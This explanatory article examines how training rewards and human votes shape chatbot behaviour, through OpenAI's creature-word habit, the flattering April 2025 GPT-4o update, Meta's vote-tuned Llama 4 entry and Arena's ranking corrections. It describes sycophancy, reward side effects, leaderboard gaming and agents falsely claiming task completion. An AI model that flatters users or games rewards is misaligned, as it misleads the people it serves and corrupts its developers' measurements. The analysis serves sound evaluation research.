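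OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The theory of ideal training leaves out this kind of spread between prompts.

The habit could also spread through the data, because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Later models could then imitate a word that reinforcement learning had made more common. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those were relevant to the question.

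OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted by The Decoder, never to mention certain creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

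The post doesn't claim that human raters liked goblins. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI built the Nerdy reward, which may not have come from people's choices at all. The case is therefore evidence of a reward's side effect and of how that effect spreads, but not of rater bias. The reward may have favoured playful writing in which goblins happened to appear, or it may have favoured the words themselves. Scoring the same reply with and without the creature would help to separate these explanations.

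It is also hard to tell whether GPT-5.5's goblins came from the fine-tuning examples, from rewards in its own training, or from both. A second reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also explain why the habit rose in parallel both with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI considers transfer from the Nerdy training the best explanation, and its evidence supports that, but the post reports no run that removed either the fine-tuning examples or the rewards and kept the other.

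### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's most serious published case involved a signal that did come from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days later, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May.

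The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

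Giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings could make a model more flattering even if nobody wanted that. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 below an honest one, while the thumbs-up reward scores it 0.6 above. If the thumbs-up reward makes up 20% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall, and training makes it rarer. If that share rises to 60% and both rewards stay the same, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and training makes it more common. OpenAI hasn't published its actual scores or weights.

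OpenAI's checks before launch gave mixed results. Its automatic tests looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

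OpenAI released the update because user tests were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem because they relied partly on the same kind of click used in training. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of this risk in 2019.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

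It also promised several changes to how it trains and releases models:

- It would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would treat problems of personality and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.
- It would give more weight to testers' impressions, and might let volunteers try some models early.

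Of the published cases about released models, this one fits rater bias best. Users rated the update well, but OpenAI judged it worse than the model it replaced. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report retraining the model with only that reward removed.

It isn't clear how new the thumbs-up signal was. The first post describes thumbs-up feedback as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says the update added a reward based on it. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, took this to be the first such reward and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

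### How far to trust a developer's own account

Outsiders can check parts of both accounts. ChatGPT users saw the flattery and saw it lessen. The Codex instruction about goblins is in a file on users' computers, and OpenAI published a command for removing it. Researchers with access to the older models can still count how often those models mention such creatures.

Admissions that make the company look bad are also fairly credible. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing the testers whose doubts it overrode, or from claiming that its own reward had made ChatGPT mention goblins often. So it is reasonable to accept that OpenAI used these rewards in training and that the habits appeared afterwards.

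The explanation of the cause is harder to verify, because nobody outside the company can repeat the comparisons. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which creatures scored higher, but the post doesn't give the size of the difference, which the training formula needs. The post also gives no starting rate for the 175% increase. For GPT-4o, there are no figures for how much the thumbs-up reward favoured agreement. To supply the missing evidence, the company would need to publish only a sample of paired outputs with their scores, and the results of training with and without the suspected reward.

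Companies also choose which failures to write about. The goblin habit was funny and mostly harmless, and the GPT-4o update was too public to ignore. Companies may never write about less visible habits, so these accounts can show that a mechanism operates in real products but not how often.

### A chatbot tuned for votes

Public voting on Chatbot Arena shows what people approve of without depending on one developer's records. The site began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operator was first called LMSYS, then LMArena, and is now called Arena. Visitors choose between two anonymous models, and the operator turns their choices into ratings. Companies advertise these ratings, so they have a reason to build models that voters like.

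In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it ranked second, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the publicly released version noticed that its answers were plainer and had fewer emojis. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more engaging than the public model's.

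LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena then added the public version to the ranking, where it placed below several older models. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that the customised one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. Meta had also labelled this one as experimental, but hadn't mentioned that the results didn't apply to the downloadable model.

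The episode suggests that tuning a model for conversation can win it a lot of votes. It doesn't show which feature won them, because the two versions may have differed in accuracy or helpfulness as well as in length and emojis. Meta also didn't disclose how it had tuned the model, so outsiders can't tell whether voters' choices were used in training.

### Correcting votes for style

The operators had been trying to separate style from substance since the previous year. LMSYS (2024) introduced a second ranking that adjusts for the length of each answer and for its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The usual way to make such an adjustment is to add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

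log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in style)

The computer estimates the strengths and c together from all the votes. If voters tend to choose longer answers whichever models wrote them, c for length is positive, and the length of a model's answers no longer counts towards its strength. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, which adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning. It would win 56% of the votes and sit about 43 points higher in the ordinary ranking, but the two would be level in the corrected ranking.

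The correction has two weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may unfairly lower the scores of models whose answers are sometimes longer because they contain more of what the user needs. It also adjusts for only four features, which don't include emojis, flattery or a chatty tone, although emojis and chattiness were what people noticed most in Meta's experimental model.

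Correcting a ranking for length and formatting doesn't change the votes behind it, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards both to whatever extent voters do.

### Many private versions, one public score

Soon after the Llama 4 episode, researchers from Cohere Labs, the Allen Institute for AI, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere criticised Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Their main complaint was that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately, 27 in one company's case, and publish only the best score. Willison (2025) gives an accessible introduction to the dispute in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

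This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with votes as the reward. Part of the advantage is luck. If 27 equally good versions each have a score that is typically off by 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in after the release. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes.

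LMArena also said that a figure seeming to show gains of more than 100 points was a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores and no data from the site. The critics had reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%, but LMArena replied that this result came from a separate test of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. It added that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed.

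LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. It also argued that any substantial gain that remains must come from a better model, but this is true only if "better" means "preferred by voters". A version that wins because it is longer and chattier keeps its advantage however many fresh votes arrive. Choosing among many versions can therefore select for rater bias even when every score measures voters' preferences accurately.

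### The voting rules in late 2026

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. The September version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limited the ranking to publicly available models and marked scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also had rules for models that appear on the site shortly before release. The company must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the score if the two models differ.

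Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still included these rules in late October 2026. Companies may still test several versions privately before choosing one, and Arena shares conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. The rules now prevent a company from showing voters one model and giving the public another, so a company that wants the high score has to release the version that earned it. But the company can still tune that version to win votes.

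Arena has continued to correct for biases in its votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and it found two new biases in them, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, as it does for style. It also still maintains the style-corrected text ranking. When a user reported in *Text style control is out of sync* (andreferretti) that a recent Gemini model was missing from the published data, an Arena employee updated the data by hand.

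Some of the newer rankings rely less on what people like. In June, Arena introduced one for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It counts user behaviour, such as downloading the resulting files or asking for another try. In July, Arena added rankings that account for factual accuracy, and in October it added a measure of whether agents take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

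By contrast, AutoEvals, another July addition, ranks models using reward models that Arena trained on millions of its users' votes. This should be much faster than waiting for people to vote, but a model can rise in the ranking by exploiting the reward model's mistakes as well as the voters' tastes.
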